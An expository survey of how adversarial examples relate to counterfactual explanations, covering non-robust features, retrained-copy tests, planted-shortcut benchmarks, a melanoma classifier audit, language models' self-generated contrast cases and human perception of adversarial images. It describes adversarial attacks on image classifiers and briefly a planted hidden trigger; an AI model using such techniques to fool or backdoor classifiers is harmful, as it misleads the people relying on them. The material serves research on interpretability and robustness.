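For an ordinary image classifier, the nearest input with another label is likely to be misclassified. Freiesleben argues that this is because training images fill a tiny part of the input space and images of different classes lie far apart, so a close input with another label probably lies where the network has to extrapolate. When such an input is misclassified, it is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, even though the two concepts are distinct.

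It also gives odd results when experts disagree. Suppose radiologists cannot agree whether a scan shows a tumour, and a change too faint to see switches the network's label from "tumour" to "no tumour". According to Freiesleben, an input that experts dispute may have no true label, in which case it cannot be adversarial. But the two scans look identical, so one of the network's two labels is wrong whichever radiologists are right.

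Freiesleben's definition also excludes changes that correct a network's mistake. Kenny and Keane showed a misclassified 8 that a network labelled correctly after an undetectable change. The altered 8 is not adversarial in Freiesleben's sense because its label is right, but it is as puzzling as the ostrich photographs. A test based only on whether people would keep their own label after the change, whatever that label is, covers both the disputed scan and the corrected 8.

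### A limit on the size of the change

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) instead use imperceptibility to separate adversarial examples from explanations, and note that this departs from Freiesleben. While searching for the counterfactuals used in training, their program treats an intermediate result as adversarial if no single feature has changed by more than a set limit. It picks the most strongly changed result within that limit and trains the network to resist the change. The method assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct label, so no expert has to judge the altered input.

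This is convenient for training, but a limit on the size of a change is a poor measure of what people can perceive. Eight of the nine datasets in the experiments contain points or table rows rather than pictures, and a small change in a table is easy to read. An applicant who learns that €200 more income would have changed the decision has received about the best explanation she could hope for. So if an adversarial change fails to explain anything, its small size cannot be the reason.

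### Changes that people can describe

Browne and Swift attribute the difference to meaning. People have words for income, age and race, but not for a single pixel's redness. A list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list of incomes and ages, so they argue that no calculation on the list can supply the missing meaning. An explanation such as "The picture is a building because this pixel is so red" is useless, even if it was computed accurately.

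They do not require the reason to be a good one. A counterfactual showing that race decided a job application explains the outcome, even if it only provides grounds for disregarding the decision. This requirement is weaker than the plausibility that many generative methods aim for, and it would not justify removing shortcut features from an explanation.

Browne and Swift's remedy for images is to look for meaning inside the network. The layers between input and output consist of units, or neurons, each of which produces a number. They imagine a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps. An explanation might then be that the network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's value was 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car".

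Olah and colleagues knew in 2020 that few neurons were easy to name. They had found one that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but another responded to cats, foxes and cars, and some had no recognisable meaning. Combinations of neurons can be as meaningful as single ones, so there is no limit to the number of candidates to check.

A named neuron would not solve the problem completely either. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a photograph until its values in an ordinary network's second-to-last layer approximately matched those of an unrelated photograph. The result still looked more like the first photograph than the second. An invisible change could presumably raise the hubcap neuron to 0.87 in the same way, without adding a hubcap. The statement about the neuron would then be true, but the word "hubcap" would wrongly suggest that the image contained one.

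Browne and Swift's standard makes explanation depend on the audience. A radiologist may recognise a change in a scan that means nothing to the patient. The change flips the label whoever is looking, but the pair of scans explains the label only to the radiologist. Browne and Swift accept this dependence, following Miller's view that people fit explanations to what the listener can be expected to understand. It is a problem only for someone who wants explanation to be a property of the network alone.

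Freiesleben objects that meaning cannot define the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals, because both occur with meaningful input features and without them. Ballet and colleagues attacked classifiers that use ordinary, readable table columns by altering features that experts considered irrelevant. Other researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactual images without first finding concepts inside the network. These examples do not refute the claim that somebody has to understand the result. Freiesleben's own definition requires that a counterfactual explanation, unlike a counterfactual, be presented in a way that a person can understand.

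### Patterns that help networks but not people

Browne and Swift treat an adversarial change as meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues ask whether it might still carry information about the class. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

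The faint texture and the dark stroke from the discussion of adversarial training differ in how far an attack can lower *y* · *f*(*x*). Suppose the texture makes pixels 0.01 brighter in one class and 0.01 darker in the other. After rescaling, *y* · *f*(*x*) is 1 for every image, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can lower it to −2. For the stroke, which changes pixels by 0.8, the same attack lowers the value only to about 0.96.

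To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They chose a new class for each training image and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that class. They then relabelled the image with the new class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these altered images and tested them on normal images with normal labels.

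| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the most convincing. If the rule relabels every dog as "cat", the visible features of dogs predict "cat" throughout the training set, and a network that learned them would call normal dogs cats. To do well on the test, the network has to learn whatever the alteration added, and that must also occur in normal cat pictures.

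In the version with random classes, a little visible information about the new class may have leaked into the images. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh measured this leak and found it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. They also tried five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. This fits the idea that different networks pick up the same faint patterns.

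The results concern whole datasets, and an individual adversarial example may not contain such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify normal images.

### Are the patterns artefacts?

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, takes seriously the possibility that networks detect features that are useful for prediction but inscrutable to people. He asks whether these features are worth investigating scientifically or are artefacts of how the networks process data. An artefact is a pattern produced by the instrument rather than the thing observed, such as lens flare in a photograph. An artefact may still carry information, as lens flare does by showing roughly where the sun was.

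The question matters most where people cannot see the right answer for themselves. A longer preprint, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, mentions using deep learning to detect planets around distant stars and to predict how proteins fold. If a network used for such a task relies on a feature no scientist can see, that feature may be a real regularity or, for example, a quirk of the telescope.

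The relabelling experiment alone cannot settle this. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a pattern left by the cameras or the image processing would help a network classify both. Ilyas and colleagues obtained similar results with several network designs, so a quirk of one design is unlikely to explain them, but the designs could still share a way of processing images.

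*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a partial answer by distinguishing types of non-robust features. Some respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to robust features. Others respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are linked to patterns people would recognise. The paper argues that non-robust features may therefore be more interpretable than adversarial changes make them appear. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, likewise credit their commenters with making some useful non-robust features visible. In some cases, then, an adversarial change might become an explanation once someone finds a better way to display it.

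*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical and proposes a stricter test of usefulness. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, not just the labels of one task. The paper concludes that non-robust features fail this test.

### Testing the claim on retrained copies

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that the new networks could classify normal images. To test whether a particular adversarial example uses a pattern from the data, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. They then measured how far this average moved between the original and the altered image, and divided the result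 by the typical distance between genuine images with those two labels.

A value near 1 means the copies respond as differently to the two images as to a real pair from the two classes. A value near 0 means the change affects little besides the attacked copy. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs". For CIFAR-10, the table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the error low even when the weights shift slightly.

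| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Searching for a different-label case means looking for the smallest change that alters the label, and the smallest changes are the most likely to be bugs. Freiesleben's demand for maximal closeness therefore tends to select quirks of a single training run. Such a quirk is a legitimate finding for an auditor who has to approve one particular network, but it would mislead a scientist who wants to know what the images contain.

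The 0.10 cut-off is a matter of choice, and Crawford and colleagues believe the two kinds of example lie on a continuum. They used two datasets of small images, and the copies in each comparison shared one design. Their method also depends on the copies learning similar decision boundaries, which they do not expect to happen with every design and dataset.

The researchers also found a simpler sign of a bug, which requires no extra copies of the network. They altered adversarial images with the kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Of the ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Of those built not to fool the other copies, 85.7% went back to the original label. Anyone who has generated a contrast case can run a similar check by cropping it slightly and querying the network again.

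Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer but did not remove the faint patterns. The average Euclidean change needed to alter the features that the copies share was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained classifier. Sharpness-aware training should therefore make contrast cases less accidental but no easier to see.

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly features used by an adversarially trained classifier, and found that ordinary training on them gave a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues retested this with attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 levels. A network trained on the rebuilt images labelled only 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks exploited features that the copies shared, so the network had apparently learned faint patterns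 from images meant to lack them. Cleaning up the training images is therefore not a dependable way to get readable contrast cases.

### When nobody can see the explanation

These views have different consequences for Woods and colleagues' chest X-ray, where an invisible change completely altered the network's output. If any true statement about what flips the label is an explanation, the hospital already has one, and replacing it with a more readable picture would hide a fact about the network. On Freiesleben's account, a radiologist must establish what the X-ray shows before anyone can call the altered version adversarial. Even if the altered version is also the nearest input with another label, it becomes an explanation only when someone presents it in a form its audience can understand. Altmeyer and colleagues' limit would classify the change by its size, so no radiologist would be needed,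 but it doesn't settle whether the change explains anything.

In Browne and Swift's view, a doctor who is shown two X-rays that look identical has not received an explanation, although the pair is evidence that the network responds to something nobody has yet described. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about this network, what it responds to may help predict lung nodules. The hospital then has to choose between keeping an accurate explanation that its doctors cannot understand and switching to a different network.

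The answer to Buckner's question determines what to do with the pattern. A pattern in the lung tissue might be a medical discovery, while one left by the X-ray machine could disappear when the hospital replaces the machine. Crawford and colleagues' test is worth running before investigating either possibility. If the change does not affect retrained copies of the network, it probably exploits a flaw in one network, and there may be no pattern in the X-rays to find.

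## Whether contrast cases reveal what the network uses

Crawford and colleagues retrained a network several times to find out what an adversarial change exploited. Few researchers are this thorough. Those who propose a new way of generating contrast cases usually compare it with older ones on a few metrics that a program can compute without human judgment.

### The usual measures

Most comparisons report validity (the share of cases that receive the intended label) and distance from the original. Many also report closeness to real data and stability. Closeness can be measured as the distance to typical examples of the new label, or as the error an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs the case. Stability is how little the case changes when the original changes slightly.

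*Contrastive explanation*, an online introduction to the subject, equates validity with truthfulness. In its example, a bank refuses Alice a loan. The banker might tell her that she would have got it if she earned $10,000 more a year, or that she would have got it if she had been in her job for three years instead of two. Both statements may be true of the same model, but if Alice hears only one, she will think that the factor it mentions decided the matter. Validity cannot distinguish the two statements from each other or from an adversarial example, which is valid as long as it changes the label.

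The toy classifier shows that the other measures don't close this gap. The original input is again (3, 2, 2), and typical negative inputs are near (1, 6, 0). The table compares the nearest negative input with the negative input we found earlier by pulling the search towards typical inputs.

| Measure | (1.56, 2, 0.08) | (1.4, 4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| receives the negative label | yes | yes |
| distance from the original | 2.4 | 3.1 |
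| distance from a typical negative input | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| largest move if the original moves by 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The input (1.4, 4, 0.2) is somewhat further from the original, but it is much closer to typical data and twice as stable. Many benchmarks would rank it first, even though it doubles *b*, which the classifier does not use. None of the four measures includes the extra query that would show that *b* has no effect.

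Judging explanations by their stability can even count against a correct one. The output of Woods and colleagues' X-ray network changes sharply when the X-ray changes slightly, so a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too, and a stable one could hide this sensitivity.

Expert ratings of realism also don't show what the network uses. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* generates altered images of the retina, which ophthalmologists and AI researchers graded and found realistic. Their grades measure how well the generator draws a diseased retina. A generator could draw one perfectly and still add a lesion that the classifier did not use.

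### Checking the case on a second network

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that research on contrast cases for images has focused too narrowly on picture quality and small changes. They prefer a poor picture that clearly shows which feature the classifier uses to a good one that does not. They also think the smallest change is often the wrong one to show. If a face is already halfway between smiling and serious, faint changes to unrelated pixels can change the label, but a larger change to the mouth is easier to understand.

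Instead, they propose fidelity, understandability and sufficiency, three criteria from a list that Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for expert systems, an older kind of AI program. Each criterion needs its own measure.

To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights. They count how many of the label-flipping images also flip the copy's label. An image that exploits a quirk of the original weights probably won't. Because this copy learns from the classifier itself, rather than from the training data as Crawford and colleagues' copies did, it should match the original more closely. Another measure compares how often the contrast cases change the dominant feature, such as one that fills much of the picture, with how often that feature really dominates the classifier's decisions.

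For understandability, they describe each picture by a list of meaningful attributes, such as 40 facial attributes for celebrity portraits, and compute

1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change in any attribute).

If one attribute changes by 1 and the rest by 0.1 on average, the result is 0.9. Sufficiency here means giving enough information to act on, a looser idea than a sufficient reason. For each image, two cases are generated and the cosine similarity of their lists of changes is subtracted from 1. The result is 0 if both cases change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

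Other researchers test their contrast cases on networks that were not built to imitate the original. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes altering small image tiles of tumour tissue so that a classifier changes its prediction about a genetic feature of the tumour. The researchers gave the altered tiles to classifiers built on three other pathology models, and the predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction. This is good evidence that the altered tiles contain a pattern associated with the genetic feature. But a generator that drew typical tissue of the target class would also pass this test, even if the original classifier relied on something else.

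### Planting the answer

None of these checks compares an explanation with a known answer. Bender and colleagues created a known answer by planting a shortcut feature. They stamped a copyright tag in the corner of celebrity portraits so that it tended to appear when the person was smiling, and trained a network to recognise smiles. An explanation that never changes the tag has missed something the network uses.

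They compared four methods that use diffusion models. ACE is the filtered attack described earlier, and DiME and FastDiME are related designs. Their own method, SCE, follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, undoes unneeded changes at every step, and prevents each new contrast case for an image from repeating the change made in the previous one.

The table gives the results for the portraits with the tag. The last column shows the share of errors removed by retraining the network on corrected data, after a simulated user who knew the right answers had marked the misleading cases. The errors were measured on data without the planted correlation.

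| Method | Labels flipped | Flips that also worked on the copy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME's validity is almost as high as SCE's and far higher than ACE's. But only about 11% of DiME's attempts flipped the label given by both the network and the copy, and correcting its cases hardly improved the network. ACE's cases were much more useful, even though it flipped far fewer labels.

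The failure is clearer on a simpler dataset. Each image shows a small square whose brightness the network must classify. The background covers far more pixels, and its brightness is correlated with the square's, so the network learns to use the background. DiME flipped 31.9% of the labels in this dataset and scored 0 for changing the dominant feature, so its cases would give a reader no reason to suspect the background. SCE flipped every label and changed the background about as often as it should have.

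The fidelity test favours SCE, because SCE searches for cases that work on one imitation of the classifier and the test checks them on another. This objection applies less to the share of errors removed. On ordinary portraits without the tag, where smiling is mostly not confounded with another feature, ACE flipped 99% of the labels and 98.0% of those flips also worked on the second imitation, compared with 81% and 92.6% for SCE.

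Like Crawford and colleagues' bugs, a flip that fails on the copy can still be a true finding about one particular network.

A hidden trigger is a planted answer that is harder to find. Someone trains a network to give a chosen label when an image contains a particular small patch, which never appears in ordinary images. A generator trained on ordinary images is unlikely to draw the patch. An unrestricted search could in principle produce it, but will usually find faint noise that flips the label with a smaller change to the image. A method may therefore miss the trigger because it cannot draw the patch or because it favors small changes, and the test alone cannot distinguish these causes.

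Tests with planted shortcuts can refute a method much more firmly than they can support it. Missing a large bright background is strong evidence against a method because that shortcut is easy to find. But a method that finds it may still miss a natural shortcut that has no clear outline and that nobody thought to test.

### An attack as the known answer

An adversarial change can be used to test other explanation methods, because the experimenter knows which part of the image was changed. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) altered only one region of each photograph until the network Inception v3 labelled the photograph "wolf spider". They then used three methods to identify the pixels responsible for the label. A good method should point to the altered region.

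The researchers took 112 photographs themselves, so that none could have been in the network's training set. A program divided each photograph into regions by colour, and the researchers attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time. This gave 608 successful attacks. Because the same photograph appears with different regions attacked, a method cannot do well by always marking the most striking object.

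One of the three methods was a plain gradient map, which marks the pixels the output is most sensitive to. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative contributions while working back through the network. LIME hides or changes patches of the picture, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Göpfert and colleagues divided the area shared by the marked pixels and the attacked region by the total area the two covered together. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 on each explanation. LIME averaged 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the gradient map 2.58. All three did clearly better than pixels chosen at random.

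The gradient map ranked last, which is surprising because the attack itself follows the gradient. One reason may be that LIME marks whole patches and the attacks filled whole regions, so the areas LIME marks tend to have roughly the right shape. LIME and the attacks divided the pictures differently, which kept LIME from getting a perfect score but did not remove this advantage. The ranks also don't show how large the differences in overlap were.

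The known answer, the altered part of the picture, may be incomplete. The attack explains why the network labelled the picture "wolf spider" rather than "flower", but the three methods were used to explain the label "wolf spider" itself. As Göpfert and colleagues point out, the unaltered part of the picture may also contribute to that label, so a method that marks some of those pixels may be right and still lose points. The test also uses pictures containing a pattern that ordinary photographs lack, so a method that finds attacks well may do worse at explaining the labels of photographs without it.

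### Removing the shortcut

A contrast case that shows a real fault in the network should help someone repair that fault. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) built a method on this idea in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around him, and researchers use his name for networks that get the right answer from the wrong cue.

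For each training image, the program generates a variant that the network labels differently. A teacher, either a person or another program, compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. Suppose the network switches from "smiling" to "serious" when the copyright tag disappears but the mouth stays the same. The teacher rejects the new label, and the altered image goes into the training data as another example of "smiling". After retraining, the tag predicts the label less reliably. The program repeats this process for several rounds.

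Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups by class and by whether the shortcut feature was present, then averaged the accuracy over the groups. A network that used only the shortcut would classify only two of the four groups correctly, so it would score 50%.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | After | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness of a square | background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
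| smiling | copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| blond hair | sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| cancer in tissue | hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| type of ovarian follicle | size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The "before" column confirms that the first two networks relied almost entirely on the planted shortcut. The follicle task is the most informative about natural shortcuts. For the first four tasks, the researchers set the strength of the correlation themselves and used 1,000 images. The follicle task came from an industrial project on whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats. Two types of follicle differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but the more developed type also tends to be larger, and the network had been using size, a shortcut nobody had planted.

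Four of the five results were better than those of any competing method, even though the competitors received perfect labels for the four groups. But this method had an advantage too, because its teacher in the main experiments was a network trained on data from which the artificial correlation had been removed. A hospital with such data could train its classifier on them directly. A human teacher needs no such data, and one did improve the network, but only in a test on the squares with a weaker correlation. A teacher who answered at random brought the network down to chance, so the gain depended on the teacher's judgements and not just on having more pictures.

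The choice of generator mattered just as much. With the same teacher and procedure, ACE left accuracy unchanged at 51.1% on squares and 55.3% on tissue, but raised it to 79.4% on smiling, almost the same as SCE. DiME made the tissue classifier worse. Contrast cases from one generator can therefore reveal a shortcut in one network and completely miss one in another.

Comparing the pictures from before and after the repair is a useful check on the generator. Before retraining, the cases changed the background, the tag or the size of the follicle, and afterwards they changed the square, the mouth or the cells inside the follicle. If the generator had only been adding features it tends to draw anyway, the changes should have stayed the same when the network changed. The evidence is selected examples rather than a count, but any auditor who can retrain a network could make the same comparison.

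The repair helped less on a classifier built on UNI, a large network already trained on pathology images, because UNI relied less on the hospital to begin with. Accuracy on the tissue task rose from 70.6% to 75.2% when the researchers trained only a final layer, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when they adjusted the whole network.

### Physicians name the changes

In most real audits, nobody knows in advance what the network uses. This was true when DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 was an early version of one later approved for use in Europe. The fifth was a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020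 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 test images that could not have been in their training data.

For each of five classifiers, the researchers trained generators to produce two versions of a skin image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. They used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, which gave 960 pairs in total. Two dermatologists independently reviewed the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier a pair belonged to. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed, at first in their own words and later also by choosing from a list compiled from those notes.

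Comparing two generated pictures with each other is a sensible precaution, because if the generator blurs the skin a little, it will probably blur both versions.

For every classifier, the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. Darker lesions usually counted as malignant, as they do for dermatologists. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns and to the number of colours. Some responded to features that have little to do with medicine, such as hair and the texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin, and not always in the same direction. Hair usually went with a benign label in dermatoscope images but could go with a malignant one in ordinary photographs. DeGrave thinks the pinkness could come from lighting or colour balance, according to Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a university news article about the audit.

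The generator itself could have introduced some of these changes. An earlier version of the technique trained the generator to make its pictures resemble real images with the target prediction. This risks the same mistake as the prototype in the toy example. If malignant images in the collection happen to contain more hair, the generator learns to add hair, whether or not hair affects the classifier's prediction. DeGrave and colleagues therefore required only that the pictures resemble real skin images of any kind. They also retrained some generators from scratch, and the same attributes changed.

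These precautions make invented differences less likely, but they don't show that every difference in a pair matters to the classifier. Each query tests the whole altered picture, so if the generator darkens a lesion and also removes some hair, the darkening alone may have changed the classification. The researchers also reduced the penalty for departing from the original until the changes were large enough to see, which leaves more room for changes that don't matter to the classifier.

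The auditors tested one attribute, colour, directly by shifting it in 20,260 real images with a formula rather than a generator. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because the test changed only the colour of real images. No comparable tool exists for adding or removing an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else, so most of the other attributes remain unconfirmed.

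The colour test also shows that counting differences is a poor way to measure their influence. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition classifier, judging a given version to be pinker in 42% of a subset of its pairs. But DeepDerm's output shifted the most.

In the ordinary photographs, the malignant versions also often had darker surrounding skin. The classifiers may respond to skin colour itself or to shadow and camera exposure, and the generator can't separate the two. DeGrave and colleagues point out that either would be a problem, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

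The audit could also easily have missed things. A patch or a faint pattern that rarely occurs in skin images would not have appeared in the generated pictures. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed and could describe. To compare the five classifiers, the researchers kept a reference image only if the pairs for all five passed a check for visual quality and opposite labels. If one classifier judged a lesion by a feature the generator drew badly, that lesion would have been dropped for all five.

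### Asking a language model for its own contrast case

A user can ask a language model for a contrast case directly, without using a separate generator. After the model classifies a text or a description, the user asks what small change would have led it to answer differently. The reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, which anyone can test by giving the altered input to the same model in a new conversation.

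Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which they could find the nearest case that the model labels differently. They described imaginary people and houses by two to four features each and asked a model, for example, whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each of their three datasets had fewer than 2,000 combinations of features, so they tested the model on all of them and obtained its complete decision boundary. They measured how far apart two cases were with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. A distance of 1 means that every feature changes from one extreme of the dataset to the other.

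The researchers tested seven models, with GPT-4.1 and o3 among the newest. When they asked for a change without saying it should be small, the altered input nearly always received the other label. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity (the share of altered inputs that received the other label) fell from 97.1% to 36.3% on the income task. The table gives the results for o3, whose validity was 100% with the first request and around 40% with the second. Excess distance is how much further the valid cases lay from the original input than the nearest possible valid case.

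| Task | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exactly the nearest case, any change | Exactly the nearest case, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

The valid answers were often uninformative. Asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases o3 described the largest house the dataset allowed, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct, but it doesn't show the point at which the model's answer changes or which feature matters most. The small changes would have been informative, but they didn't change the model's answer.

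Mayne and colleagues tested several explanations for the failures, and the one that remains is that the models predict their own answers badly near the boundary. A model that labels the same case inconsistently would have a boundary that is hard to hit, but when they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed cases failed under every wording. They also report that models can calculate the distance measure reliably, so its difficulty doesn't explain the failures. Other distance measures and 20 other versions of the request gave the same pattern.

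A more recent test appears more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change the labels the models themselves had given. Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

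Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived without knowing the smallest edit that would have changed the label. A model can also pass their test without knowing anything about itself. If it turns a scathing review into a glowing one, any competent classifier will change its label. Larger models are better at recognising and writing glowing reviews, which may account for much of the improvement. A good control would have a different model write the edits. If those edits changed the label equally often, the first model's success would show skill with reviews rather than special knowledge of its own decisions.

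One of their comparisons shows how the usual measures can mislead. In some tests, the model had to name the words that had decided its label before editing them. The edits became smaller and a greater share of them fell on words that people had marked, but they flipped the label less often. Judging these explanations by how sensible they looked would have favoured the version that described the model's behaviour less accurately.

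Neither study included a model released in 2026, so the current rate of failure may be different.

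## How people see adversarial images

Researchers who call an adversarial change invisible or meaningless have often judged it only by looking at a few examples themselves. Psychologists have tested such claims on groups of participants. Participants say what they see in an image, or guess how a machine labelled it, and the researchers compare their answers with the network's. These experiments don't present the images as explanations, but the results matter for contrast cases because a viewer has to find the difference between two images before that difference can explain anything.

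### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with a total of 1,800 online participants. They told participants about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes gives them surprising labels. The participants then looked at pictures that had received such labels and, in most of the experiments, guessed the machine's label.

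Five of the experiments used fooling images, which have no original. An algorithm makes them by changing a pattern until a network confidently assigns it a class such as "bagel". The other three used altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a new surface texture. The images in these three are closer to different-label cases because each has an original.

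Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the network on average.

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% | 98% |
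| same patterns | network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% |
| same patterns | one of 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| same patterns, "What is this?" | one of 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| 8 patterns like television static | which pattern fits a given label | 29% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 100 altered digits | one of nine digits, leaving out the original | 16% | 11% | 89% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy corner | network's label or a random one | 73% | 50% | 87% |
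| 106 objects with a new texture | network's label or a random one | 60% | 50% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone conclude that people's intuitions are a good guide to the labels a machine will give, even for pictures made to fool it. Average agreement suggests a weaker connection. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance is one match, so a participant needed only two to beat it. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this rule. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the images.

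The last column is still good evidence that a connection exists, since 88% is far above 45%, but it doesn't show how strong the connection is. For the altered digits, 89% of participants did better than chance, yet on average people picked the network's label only 16% of the time, when guessing would give 11%.

### What a choice between labels can show

People can agree with a network well above chance without seeing the object it names. For example, a participant might recognise nothing in any of the 48 patterns. In half of them, she might notice a colour or shape that fits six of the 48 labels, including the network's, and pick one of those six at random. In the other half, she would notice nothing useful and pick at random from all the labels on offer.

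Suppose she has to choose between the network's label and one drawn at random from the other 47. On the half of the patterns where she has noticed a colour or shape, the random label fails to fit it 42 times out of 47, and she picks the network's label. The other five times she guesses, so she agrees with the network 95% of the time on these patterns. She only guesses on the other half, which brings her overall average down to 72%. If she chooses from all 48 labels instead, she agrees one time in six when she has noticed a colour or shape and one time in 48 when she hasn't, which averages 9%.

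Dujmović and colleagues ran an experiment that can separate this strategy from real recognition. They gave people four possible labels for each of ten patterns. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones. Another 100 chose between the network's label and three alternatives that the researchers had picked to suit the same visible features. For example, one pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano", so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

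| Labels on offer | Imaginary participant | Real participants | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| network's label and one random label | 72% | 74% | 50% |
| all 48 labels | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| network's label and three random labels | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| network's label and three that suit the same features | 25% | 28.5% | 25% |

The assumptions about the imaginary participant were chosen to fit the first two rows, so only the last two test the idea. Real people's agreement with the network nearly disappeared when the alternative labels suited the picture equally well. The network was over 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

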